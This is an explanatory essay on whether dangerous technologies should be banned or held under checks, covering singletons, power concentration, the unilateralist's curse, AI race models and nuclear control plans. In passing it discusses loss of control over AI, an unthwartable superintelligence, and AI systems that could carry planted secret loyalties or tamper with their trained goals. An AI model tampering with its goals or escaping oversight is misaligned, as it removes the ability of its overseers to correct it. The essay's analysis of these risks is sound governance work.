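# Banning Dangerous Technology or Governing Those Who Hold It

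## The question: ban the technology, or govern those who hold it

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop or keep a technology because it is too dangerous. Scientists, campaigners and governments have proposed it for atomic bombs, germ weapons, machines that copy themselves, and artificial intelligence that would outperform people at almost everything. Supporters of the main alternative believe somebody will build the technology anyway, so they would put the effort into institutions that make its holders, whether one or many, use it well.

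Suppose ten states have the engineers and factories to build a new weapon that could destroy a large country in an afternoon, but none has built it yet. Their governments agree not to build it. If one state then builds the weapon in secret, it can dictate terms to the other nine, so each state has a reason to keep a small programme of its own. Inspections can reassure them only if no government can turn the inspectors away, which requires a force that can compel even the strongest state to admit them. That force might come from nine states acting together, a world body with an army, or the strongest state acting alone. In each case, the ten states have removed one danger by creating an actor that none of them can resist, and they now need to know what will stop that actor from abusing its power.

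They could instead hand the weapon to a joint body bound by rules. Or all ten could build it and trust that fear of retaliation will keep anyone from using it. That may work for a long time among ten cautious governments, but less well once a reckless general or a thief gets hold of one.

### The terms

A capable actor is any state, firm, group or person able to develop the technology. A holdout is a capable actor that refuses to join a ban or secretly breaks it.

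Relinquishment can be comprehensive, covering a whole field, or narrow, covering one application or line of research. The computer scientist Bill Joy started much of the modern argument by proposing the comprehensive kind. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, quotes Joy's prescription as giving up "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and rejects it. An essay in Communications of the ACM proposes a much narrower version, called fine-grained relinquishment. One example is a ban on physical machines that carry the code for their own replication, so that machines could replicate only by fetching the code from a central secure server. Even this modest rule involves regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and someone to run the server.

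An independent power centre is an actor that no other actor can reliably command. A sovereign state is the usual example. A large firm is independent within limits, since it has its own money and staff but answers to a government that can fine or close it.

Power is concentrated when one actor or a few can impose their will and the rest cannot remove or check them. Being very rich or having the largest army does not by itself meet this definition, because others may still be able to resist. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this ability to resist, which it describes as keeping power "contestable", as central to the problem. Rulers have always needed soldiers, who might refuse an order, and officials, who might stall. A ruler who could replace both groups with obedient machines would no longer face this unplanned check. The essay also borrows the sociologist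 Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. A senior police official, for example, may have a great deal of political power but no fame or fortune. This separation is also a check, and it weakens as one kind of power becomes easier to convert into the others.

Singleton is a broader and more abstract term. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that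 it spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, and that it prescribes enough to coordinate all of world society. But a government of the entire Earth would not count if independent colonies in space lay within reach.

A singleton therefore need not be a concentration of power in the sense used here. A world republic whose voters can dismiss their leaders is a singleton, but people can still contest power within it. Power can also be concentrated without a singleton, as when a junta rules one country without check while other states exist alongside it.

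### Three responses

The simplest response is to let nobody have the technology. People who favour a ban fear the technology itself more than any particular owner, because they expect that sooner or later someone will use it, cause an accident with it or steal it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will one day find "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple procedures that a small group with ordinary schooling and ordinary means could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today but thinks their discovery is likely if institutions carry on as they are. Some might be what he calls dominant, so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them. His clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which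 he considers logically possible but implausible. He worries more about destructive self-replicating machines.

A second possibility is that one body, or a few, hold the technology under checks such as voters, courts, auditors, and controls that no one person can operate alone. Supporters of this option mainly fear that many owners would race each other and that any of them could make a mistake. The best short list of the benefits they hope for comes from a critic, Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar grants that a sole developer of AI would feel no pressure to skimp on safety to beat a rival, that great powers would not go to war if a single country held all the power, and that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Hadshar doubts that such concentration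 would be good overall, partly because the process of reaching it would raise the stakes of competition and tempt powerful actors to take risks. But the benefits are real, and anyone arguing against central control has to address them.

Another option is for many actors to hold the technology and defend themselves against one another or deter one another. The main fear behind this option is a ruler whom nobody can remove. Hadshar's historical example is the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Bostrom explains that such regimes are usually limited by the world outside them. Other states may overtake a badly run country or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and the sight of better-off neighbours encourages reform or revolt. None of these checks operates under a bad singleton, a single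 power governing the whole world, because there are no other states. Spreading the technology among many actors preserves the checks, but it works only if defence or deterrence holds, which can depend on the order in which inventions arrive. Nielsen points out that the effect of a working missile shield depends on whether it comes before or after many states have long-range missiles. Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defences arrive first.

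The boundaries between the three are not firm. If the states in the opening example can enforce their ban only by letting the enforcer keep a few of the forbidden weapons, then the ban they signed is really possession by one body, and they should judge it as that.

### The trade-off

A ban needs an enforcer strong enough to stop every holdout, and that enforcer can abuse its power. Dispersing power avoids the risk of a single powerful abuser but leaves more parties able to cause a disaster.

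How strong the enforcer has to be depends on how badly the capable actors want to cheat, which may be less than people assume. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses made-up numbers to illustrate a race between two countries to build superintelligence. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself.) Each country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds the system alone and 60% if its rival builds it first. If the rival is rushing, there is a strong argument for rushing too. But suppose the risk drops to 10% if both go slowly. A country whose rival is holding back would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best to join as long as the others do. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a stag hunt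 than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

Where the incentives look like this, a ban mostly needs to reassure each player that the others are complying, and inspectors can do much of that. But Carlsmith concedes that some player may not believe in the danger at all and will rush ahead whatever the others do. An enforcer therefore has to be strong enough to stop the capable actor who is hardest to persuade, even if that actor is a great power.

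Within a single country, this problem is familiar and fairly mild. Carlsmith gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, so the power to refuse permission is separate from the power the technology confers. Rival states have no neutral third party to play this role, so he argues that the two powers become much harder to separate. An international regime for AI would also have to overcome extreme commercial and military incentives, including those of the United States and China, and he expects it to bring "unprecedented risks of abuse". He is most troubled by plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then imposes restraint on everyone else.

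An enforcer needs to find violators as well as have the force to stop them, and the harder the banned work is to detect, the more power to search it needs. A few researchers improving an algorithm are much harder to spot than a large data centre. Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to rule out every such project would be frightening in itself, even with technical protections for privacy.

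This doesn't make dispersal the safe default, because a world without a ban may not stay dispersed if someone wins the race for the technology. Bostrom describes a state, or a small elite, that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess everyone else, perhaps becoming a singleton. He argues that a singleton set up beforehand by the world could have shared the benefits more fairly. It is also unclear whether extinction or a bad singleton would be worse. Extinction is irreversible, but a bad singleton could be too, since Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might be stable for ever. Carlsmith declines to rank permanent authoritarianism against loss of control over AI, and is sceptical of people who feel able to ignore either.

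The two aims also agree in places. A ban that keeps a weapon from terrorists keeps it from a would-be tyrant too. Carlsmith notes that governments that see no risk of losing control of AI would still have a plausible reason to join a regime of restraint, because they would want to stop any one nation from trying to gain military supremacy. Delay can give legislatures and courts time to adapt their checks before the technology arrives. An actor that drops out of a race without forcing others to follow creates no enforcer, although it does not reduce the danger from those still racing. Hadshar gives the example of auditing the goals that developers have trained into an AI system, which makes it harder for a faction to plant a secret loyalty there and for the AI itself to tamper with those goals. Such measures are worth having whichever danger one fears more, but they do not settle what to do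 about a determined holdout.

### Five questions

The balance between these dangers differs a great deal from one technology to another. Five questions bring out most of the difference.

1. How many actors are capable? Ten governments can negotiate round one table, and each can keep an eye on the other nine. Ten thousand laboratories can do neither. The number also changes with time, usually upwards, as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads.

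2. Can outsiders see the work? Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, is easiest where there is a chokepoint: a scarce and visible input such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, drew the contrast between nuclear weapons, which for a time at least required rare materials and closely guarded information, and later technologies for which he thought knowledge alone would be enough.

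3. What does the world give up? A weapon with no other use costs little to forgo. Many dangerous techniques are close relatives of useful ones, and the mathematician John von Neumann, in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, held that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". A ban on a whole field also has a cost in time, since people go on dying of whatever the field might have cured.

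4. How much harm can one holdout do? Some violations are serious and survivable. Nielsen mentions Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway, a horror that led to grief and perhaps to new laws but did not threaten humanity. If a single violation could end civilisation, a ban that works almost everywhere may still fail at its purpose.

5. Who checks the enforcer? Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and writing in sunset clauses, under which the enforcer's powers lapse unless the parties renew them. Each of these devices needs someone outside the enforcer who is able to insist on it.

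## Why a ban gets harder as more actors can break it

A ban on a dangerous technology holds only as long as every capable actor keeps to it. Suppose n actors could break the ban, and each independently does so with probability p within some period. All n comply with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one breaks the ban is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance of a breach is about 23% with five actors, just over 50% with fourteen, and 92% with fifty. To bring the risk with fifty actors back down to 23%, an enforcer would have to cut each one's p to about 0.5%. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors. If 5% is the chance per year, the chance of a breach among five actors within ten years is 92%, because each actor has ten opportunities.

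Some actors may be more likely to break a ban than others. If nine careful governments each have a 1% chance of cheating and one reckless government has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one cheats is 54%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the reckless one. Adding more careful governments would raise the risk only slightly, while adding a second reckless one would raise it a great deal.

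Real governments and firms don't decide independently, either. They fear the same wars, read much the same research and copy one another. If they always made the same choice, the risk of a breach would stay at 5% however many there were. Partial correlation gives something in between. Suppose that nine periods in ten are calm, with a 2% chance that any given actor breaks the ban, and that the tenth brings a crisis in which the chance rises to 32%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one actor breaks the ban is now 17% for five actors and 67% for fifty. The expected number of violators is the same as if actors decided independently, so breaches are rarer but involve more actors on average. In a crisis, about sixteen of the fifty would break the ban together, and an enforcer that could handle one or two violators might not be able to handle sixteen.

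### The unilateralist's curse

Even among people of goodwill, p would not be close to zero. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their actors all want what is best for everyone, and each wants to go ahead with a project only if its value to the world is positive. But each actor sees the true value plus a random error, and it takes only one actor to launch the project.

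Suppose a project has a true value of −1, meaning the world would be better off without it, and each actor's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which requires an error larger than +1 and happens 16% of the time. With four such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half, and with ten it is 82%. None of the ten is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth. But the project goes ahead if the most optimistic actor's estimate is positive, and that estimate will typically be around +0.5. Adding actors tends to push the highest estimate further above the true value, even as the average becomes more accurate.

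One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it by being more cautious, just as sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated the item most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for going ahead when projects are as likely to be good as bad and the errors are as large as the usual differences in value. With two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. In the example above, four actors who used the threshold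 of 1 would launch the bad project about 9% of the time instead of 50%. If the true value were +1, at least one of them would still go ahead 94% of the time.

A majority vote lowers the risk further. If five actors judge the bad project separately, there is a 58% chance that at least one will launch it, but a majority of the five would approve it only about 3% of the time. This is a reason to make such decisions jointly, for example through a treaty, even if none of the actors means harm.

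The remedies require the actors to recognise their situation and to be willing to defer. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the unilateralist's curse does not afflict every group of agents, because those who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. The objection is fair but limited. Bostrom and colleagues accept it for ideally rational agents, but doubt that human beings can do the necessary calculations, or that a real project's value can be expressed as a single number.

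Bostrom and colleagues also concede, more troublingly, that a rule of deferring to one's peers would have stopped many of the dissidents and inventors whom people now admire. It would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither reply settles the matter for ordinary science. But the record of admired dissidents is a poor guide for technologies that could kill millions, because society could recover from those dissidents' mistakes.

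The curse also works in reverse. When everyone has to agree before anything happens, the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. The same formula therefore applies to making a ban as well as to breaking one. If 128 states had to agree to a treaty and each had an independent 1% chance of blocking it, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them would.

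### The race to be first

Most states and firms also care who gets the technology, which makes restraint harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

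Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking more risks.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose one team reduces its precautions by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. It would have won 1/n of the time, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), and the resulting chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

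The number of teams matters because of that 1/n. One of ten teams expects to win only a tenth of the time, so it will seldom face the consequences of its carelessness, yet cutting corners improves its chance of winning by as much as if it were one of two. With µ and e both set at 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Reducing the enmity, e, to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams but leaves it at 60% for five.

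More information can raise the risk. For two teams with µ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay in front. This is a problem for a ban, because inspectors who check for compliance may also learn who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

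In the model, adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill counts for a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. But adding teams lowers the risk only where it is already fairly low.

The model gives reason to expect that the pressure a ban has to overcome will usually grow with the number of competitors, even if they all fear a disaster equally. Its percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on an invented scale for skill and safety. The model also doesn't let teams stay out of the race or sign an agreement.

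### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether an agreement could relieve that pressure depends on what an actor would do if it were sure the others would hold back. It would still defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would hold back too.

The two countries in Carlsmith's 2026 illustration were in a stag hunt, with a 50%, 60% or 10% risk of extinction depending on who rushed. Testing how secure this result is requires values for the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose the first country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared world halfway between at 0.75, and extinction at 0. Carlsmith gives no such values and says only that the shared world lies somewhere between the other two.

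| What the two countries do | Chance that humanity survives | Expected value to the first country |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 90% | 0.675 |
| The first rushes, the second goes slowly | 50% | 0.5 |
| The first goes slowly, the second rushes | 40% | 0.2 |
| Both rush, with equal chances of winning | 45% | 0.35 |

If the second country goes slowly, the first does better to go slowly as well (0.675 against 0.5). If the second rushes, the first does better to rush (0.35 against 0.2). Both going slowly and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, which makes this a stag hunt. For it to become a prisoner's dilemma, the first country would have to value a world led by its rival less than about a ninth as much as a world led by itself. Some governments may feel that way about each other, but it is a strong condition.

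More hopefully, Carlsmith suggests that going slowly may be the better choice even against a rival who rushes, if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one because either could go wrong. He also warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, so a government that announces its opponent will obviously cheat gives that opponent a reason to cheat.

Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder as the number of rivals grows. With the values in the table, the first country should go slowly if it is at least 46% sure that nobody else will rush. With one rival that it is 95% sure will go slowly, it is well above that threshold. If it has fifteen such rivals, judges each independently of the rest, and the values stay roughly the same, its confidence that all of them will go slowly is still just sufficient. With sixteen, that confidence falls to 44% and the country should rush,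 although it distrusts no one in particular and would much prefer that everyone went slowly. An inspectorate that raised its confidence in each rival to 99% would make cooperation worthwhile again, even with seventy rivals.

Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He argues that rushing is the better choice for an AI developer whatever the others do, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and that coordination is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The paper is preliminary, and he wrote it with AI assistance. Its main test case is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That shows how quickly two enemies at war will adopt a weapon that hurts the other side, but it is little evidence about Carlsmith's case, in which the country that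 wins the race may be destroyed by its own invention. The disagreement is ultimately about whether decision-makers believe in that danger. If they don't, they are acting on different payoffs from those in the table.

### Does everything possible get built?

So far the actors have had a choice, but some people think, based on a longer view of history, that the choice only affects when a technology arrives. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture says that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives examples of how long this can take. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before there were helicopters, and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of the 1820s was mostly built by 1991.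 It may be enough for a small group, or even one person, to want the capability.

Sandberg does not take the conjecture quite literally, because resources and time are finite and there must be simple machines that no one will ever make. He thinks the interesting question is whether an advanced civilisation could acquire any significant capability that somebody in it wanted.

The conjecture resembles the formula for n actors, with years in place of actors. If the chance that someone will build a thing is the same each year, however small, the chance that it will eventually be built approaches certainty. But the yearly chance can fall. If it starts at 5% and halves every year, because people lose interest or find something better, the total chance never reaches 10%. The conjecture therefore depends on two empirical assumptions, that somebody will always want the thing and that making it won't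 get much harder. Sandberg observes that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread.

The word "eventually" also matters for a ban. A technology that arrives in two hundred years, after defences against it have been developed, may do far less damage than it would next year. Sandberg's main conclusion from the conjecture is that people should pay attention to the order in which technologies arrive.

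Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. He made the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, in response to an old saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody to go through it. In his account, any one society may ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the first society must eventually adopt it too or lose its resources to the rival. This can happen without anyone planning or wanting it. Over enough time, most of the societies that remain are ones that adopted the technology.

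Dafoe's best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The country had firearms when the regime began, but the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and eventually the country largely forgot how. The arrangement lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demonstrated the damage their cannon could do to the shore. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors were importing Western industry as fast as they could.

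Japan had been able to abstain from guns because one government controlled every gunmaker in the country and the sea kept foreign forces away. Once a foreign fleet could reach the coast, Japan faced armed forces that its government did not control.

Broader evidence supports this mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined the adoption of technology across countries. They argue that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. The pressure therefore varies with the level of competition. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks it still greatly influences domestic politics. A country that doesn't expect to be attacked can forgo some technologies, at least for a while.

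### The record of restraint

Governments and firms sometimes give up a promising technology despite competition. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been collecting examples, and in an online discussion he put the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which still needed a proper investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the project, mentions a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned and nobody built, radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun.

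Maas argues that people underestimate how often dangerous technologies are abandoned. Abandoned designs get much less attention than weapons that were built. People also tend to assume later that a project was cancelled because it could never have worked, even when those who cancelled it were worried about the risk, a treaty or the country's reputation.

That is a good warning against treating every invention as inevitable, but the list mixes very different cases. Some entries are delays that nobody intended, such as the thousands of years weavers went without the flying shuttle because no one thought of it. Others are disputable. The essay attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a taste for petrol cars, which buyers saw as more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of batteries may explain as much. And in some cases, as Maas says, the technology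 looked too expensive or duplicated something the state already had. For example, three powers with nuclear weapons had little need for death dust.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, is a stricter collection. It includes only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

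Geoengineering is the most useful of the three for the argument about the number of actors, because the paper on the unilateralist's curse used it as a hypothetical in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one did. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth between one trillion and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of this century, and lists it as a temptation that large countries have been resisting since at least 2006. If there were twenty capable nations, each with an independent 5% chance per year of going ahead, the chance of twenty years passing without a large-scale attempt would be about one in a billion. The true chance per nation must therefore have been far below 5%, or something must have been holding all of them back together.

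*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a review of six cases of restraint, attributes some of that restraint to protest, including the cancellation of a prominent geoengineering project. Its author spent only two to five hours on each case, so the finding is little more than a lead to follow up.

The geoengineering case probably does not refute Dafoe. A country that cools the planet pays for it alone, shares the benefit with everyone and gains no power over its neighbours, so competition does not select for countries that do it. A counterexample would be a technology that gave its owner a large advantage over rivals, that several of those rivals could build, and that all of them left alone for a long time without a good substitute. The nuclear programmes that states abandoned come closest, but some other states kept their weapons. The surveys generally count decisions by particular actors to stop, whereas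 a ban on something catastrophic needs all n actors to stop. Maas is also cautious about applying his cases to AI, which makes money at intermediate stages, has no single owner and provokes less public aversion than some of the technologies that states gave up.

Sandberg found a similar pattern in successful and unsuccessful bans, none of which was watertight. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when many parties are involved, the incentives are strong, and people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. The US government largely failed in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, which amounts to a few pages of algorithm that anyone can copy. Most countries ban human reproductive cloning and hardly anyone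 has tried it, but hardly anyone wants it either.

A law can sometimes reduce the number of actors who have to comply. The 2006 US law against online gambling stopped American banks and card companies from processing the payments, rather than trying to deal with every gambling site or gambler. Banks are fewer than gamblers, easier to find, and have more to lose. Some people got round the law, but Sandberg credits it with holding back the growth of a market aimed at Americans. The same reasoning explains the interest in chokepoints for more dangerous technologies, but it applies only to technologies that have one.

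According to Sandberg, bans also work better on research than on finished products. Scientists mostly work openly in law-abiding institutions and need grants and good reputations, while smugglers are already breaking the law. An early ban therefore applies to fewer and more cooperative people, though the danger is hardest to demonstrate at that stage.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide what to do about weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. They have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of the year, and seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting work on a set of rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*,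 the conference instead gave itself until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord and did not commit to making the result binding.

Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries had pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules on the weapons, but that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this. A treaty among the supporters would have left the opponents free to continue. Those opponents included some of the states best able to build the weapons, whose restraint the treaty would need most.

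The procedure made agreement harder. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. This is the mirror image of the unilateralist's curse, except that the curse involves honest mistakes about the common good, and the states that objected were probably pursuing their own advantage. If so, better information would not have changed their minds.

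Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, however, because members of the same convention adopted a protocol in 1995 banning laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross praised it as the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Armies gave up very little under the ban, because few wanted blinding lasers and those interested in the field could still develop lasers that dazzle soldiers or disable sensors.

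Autonomous weapons differ on every count in Sandberg's list. Armies want them, and already use systems that come close. Mother Jones describes drones in Ukraine whose software takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach to a target. The parts are cheap, and an inspector could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone waits for a human order before it fires. Many parties can make these weapons, and more will be able to by the time talks on an agreement resume. Individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors have no seat in Geneva, but Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, warned after the conference that they can already buy or build some.

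## Nuclear weapons: international ownership, a simple ban, and the treaty that followed

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had publicly promised to seek international arrangements to keep atomic energy out of war. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to do this. The committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

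*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, set out what its five writers had agreed on after about seven weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the negotiations over atomic energy and their lessons, describe it as the most detailed plan for international control that anyone in the United States produced.

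### Why inspection would not be enough

All five consultants came to reject the obvious idea they had started with, a treaty outlawing the bomb and inspectors to see that states obeyed it, because most of the steps that lead to nuclear power also lead to a bomb. A reactor can produce useful heat and plutonium at the same time. If states may run such reactors but may not put the plutonium into weapons, an inspector has to work out what the operator intends to do with it, and those intentions can change after the inspector has left.

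The inspectors would also have to be numerous and very good. Barnard and colleagues thought that every stage from ore to weapon needed some control, on each of the possible routes to a bomb. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive kind of uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check staff as well as meters, keep track of where scientists and probably students were working, and pry into industrial secrets, which Americans would probably hate as much as anyone. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job. The inspectors would soon know less than the people they inspected, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

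The consultants' remaining objection was that a government that fears its neighbour is cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme, even if it signed the treaty in good faith. That is how cooperation breaks down in a stag hunt, and they did not believe inspectors could prevent it while rival national industries were all a few steps from a bomb. They still considered inspection vital, but wanted to make it much easier.

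### An owner for every dangerous step

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone would run the mines, the refineries, the plants that enrich uranium, and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, partly so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

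Anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they said the ore was for. Inspectors would not have to prove what the owner intended, because the mine itself would be enough to raise the alarm. A secret programme would need a long chain of illegal, conspicuous operations, and the consultants thought no state could hide them all. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in.

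The scheme depended on control of uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium yields bomb material only if there is uranium to start with. Rich uranium ores occur in relatively few places. The consultants admitted that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain a chain reaction.

States and companies would keep the rest of the field, under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power with "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with something that made it unsuitable for a bomb. The consultants thought a state that seized the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is broadly right for plutonium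 but too sweeping for uranium, since power stations today run on fuel too dilute for a bomb. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move, but they were wrong from the start to put denatured plutonium on the safe side.

The Authority would answer to a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, which would review its work much as committees of Congress review an American agency. Its military weakness was also a safeguard. The consultants did not expect it to be able to defend its plants against the countries they stood in, and thought that any UN guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, its rivals could seize those on theirs and be no worse off.

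The plan put the dangerous technology in the hands of one body but left armed force with independent countries, so that no enforcer would be too powerful to resist. But if the arrangement collapsed, several countries would have bomb factories that they did not have before. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate who later presented a version of the plan at the UN, estimated that another country starting afresh might need several years to produce a bomb, but that one which seized an international plant might manage it in 12 months. The consultants accepted this risk because they expected a national arms race without the plan, and that seemed worse.

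### What Baruch changed

Baruch was a financier with close ties to business who took a harder line on the Soviet Union. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of the reasoning behind it but put much more weight on punishment. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punitive action. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants.

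Baruch also wanted no state to be able to veto the penalties. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block action against a violator, even when it is the violator. Baruch argued that a bomb would leave no time for debate, and that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to build bombs. The argument seems strong, but the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted on a council made up largely of America's friends, and the veto was its only protection there. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the veto had almost no strategic value anyway, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, and states could go to war without the Council's permission.

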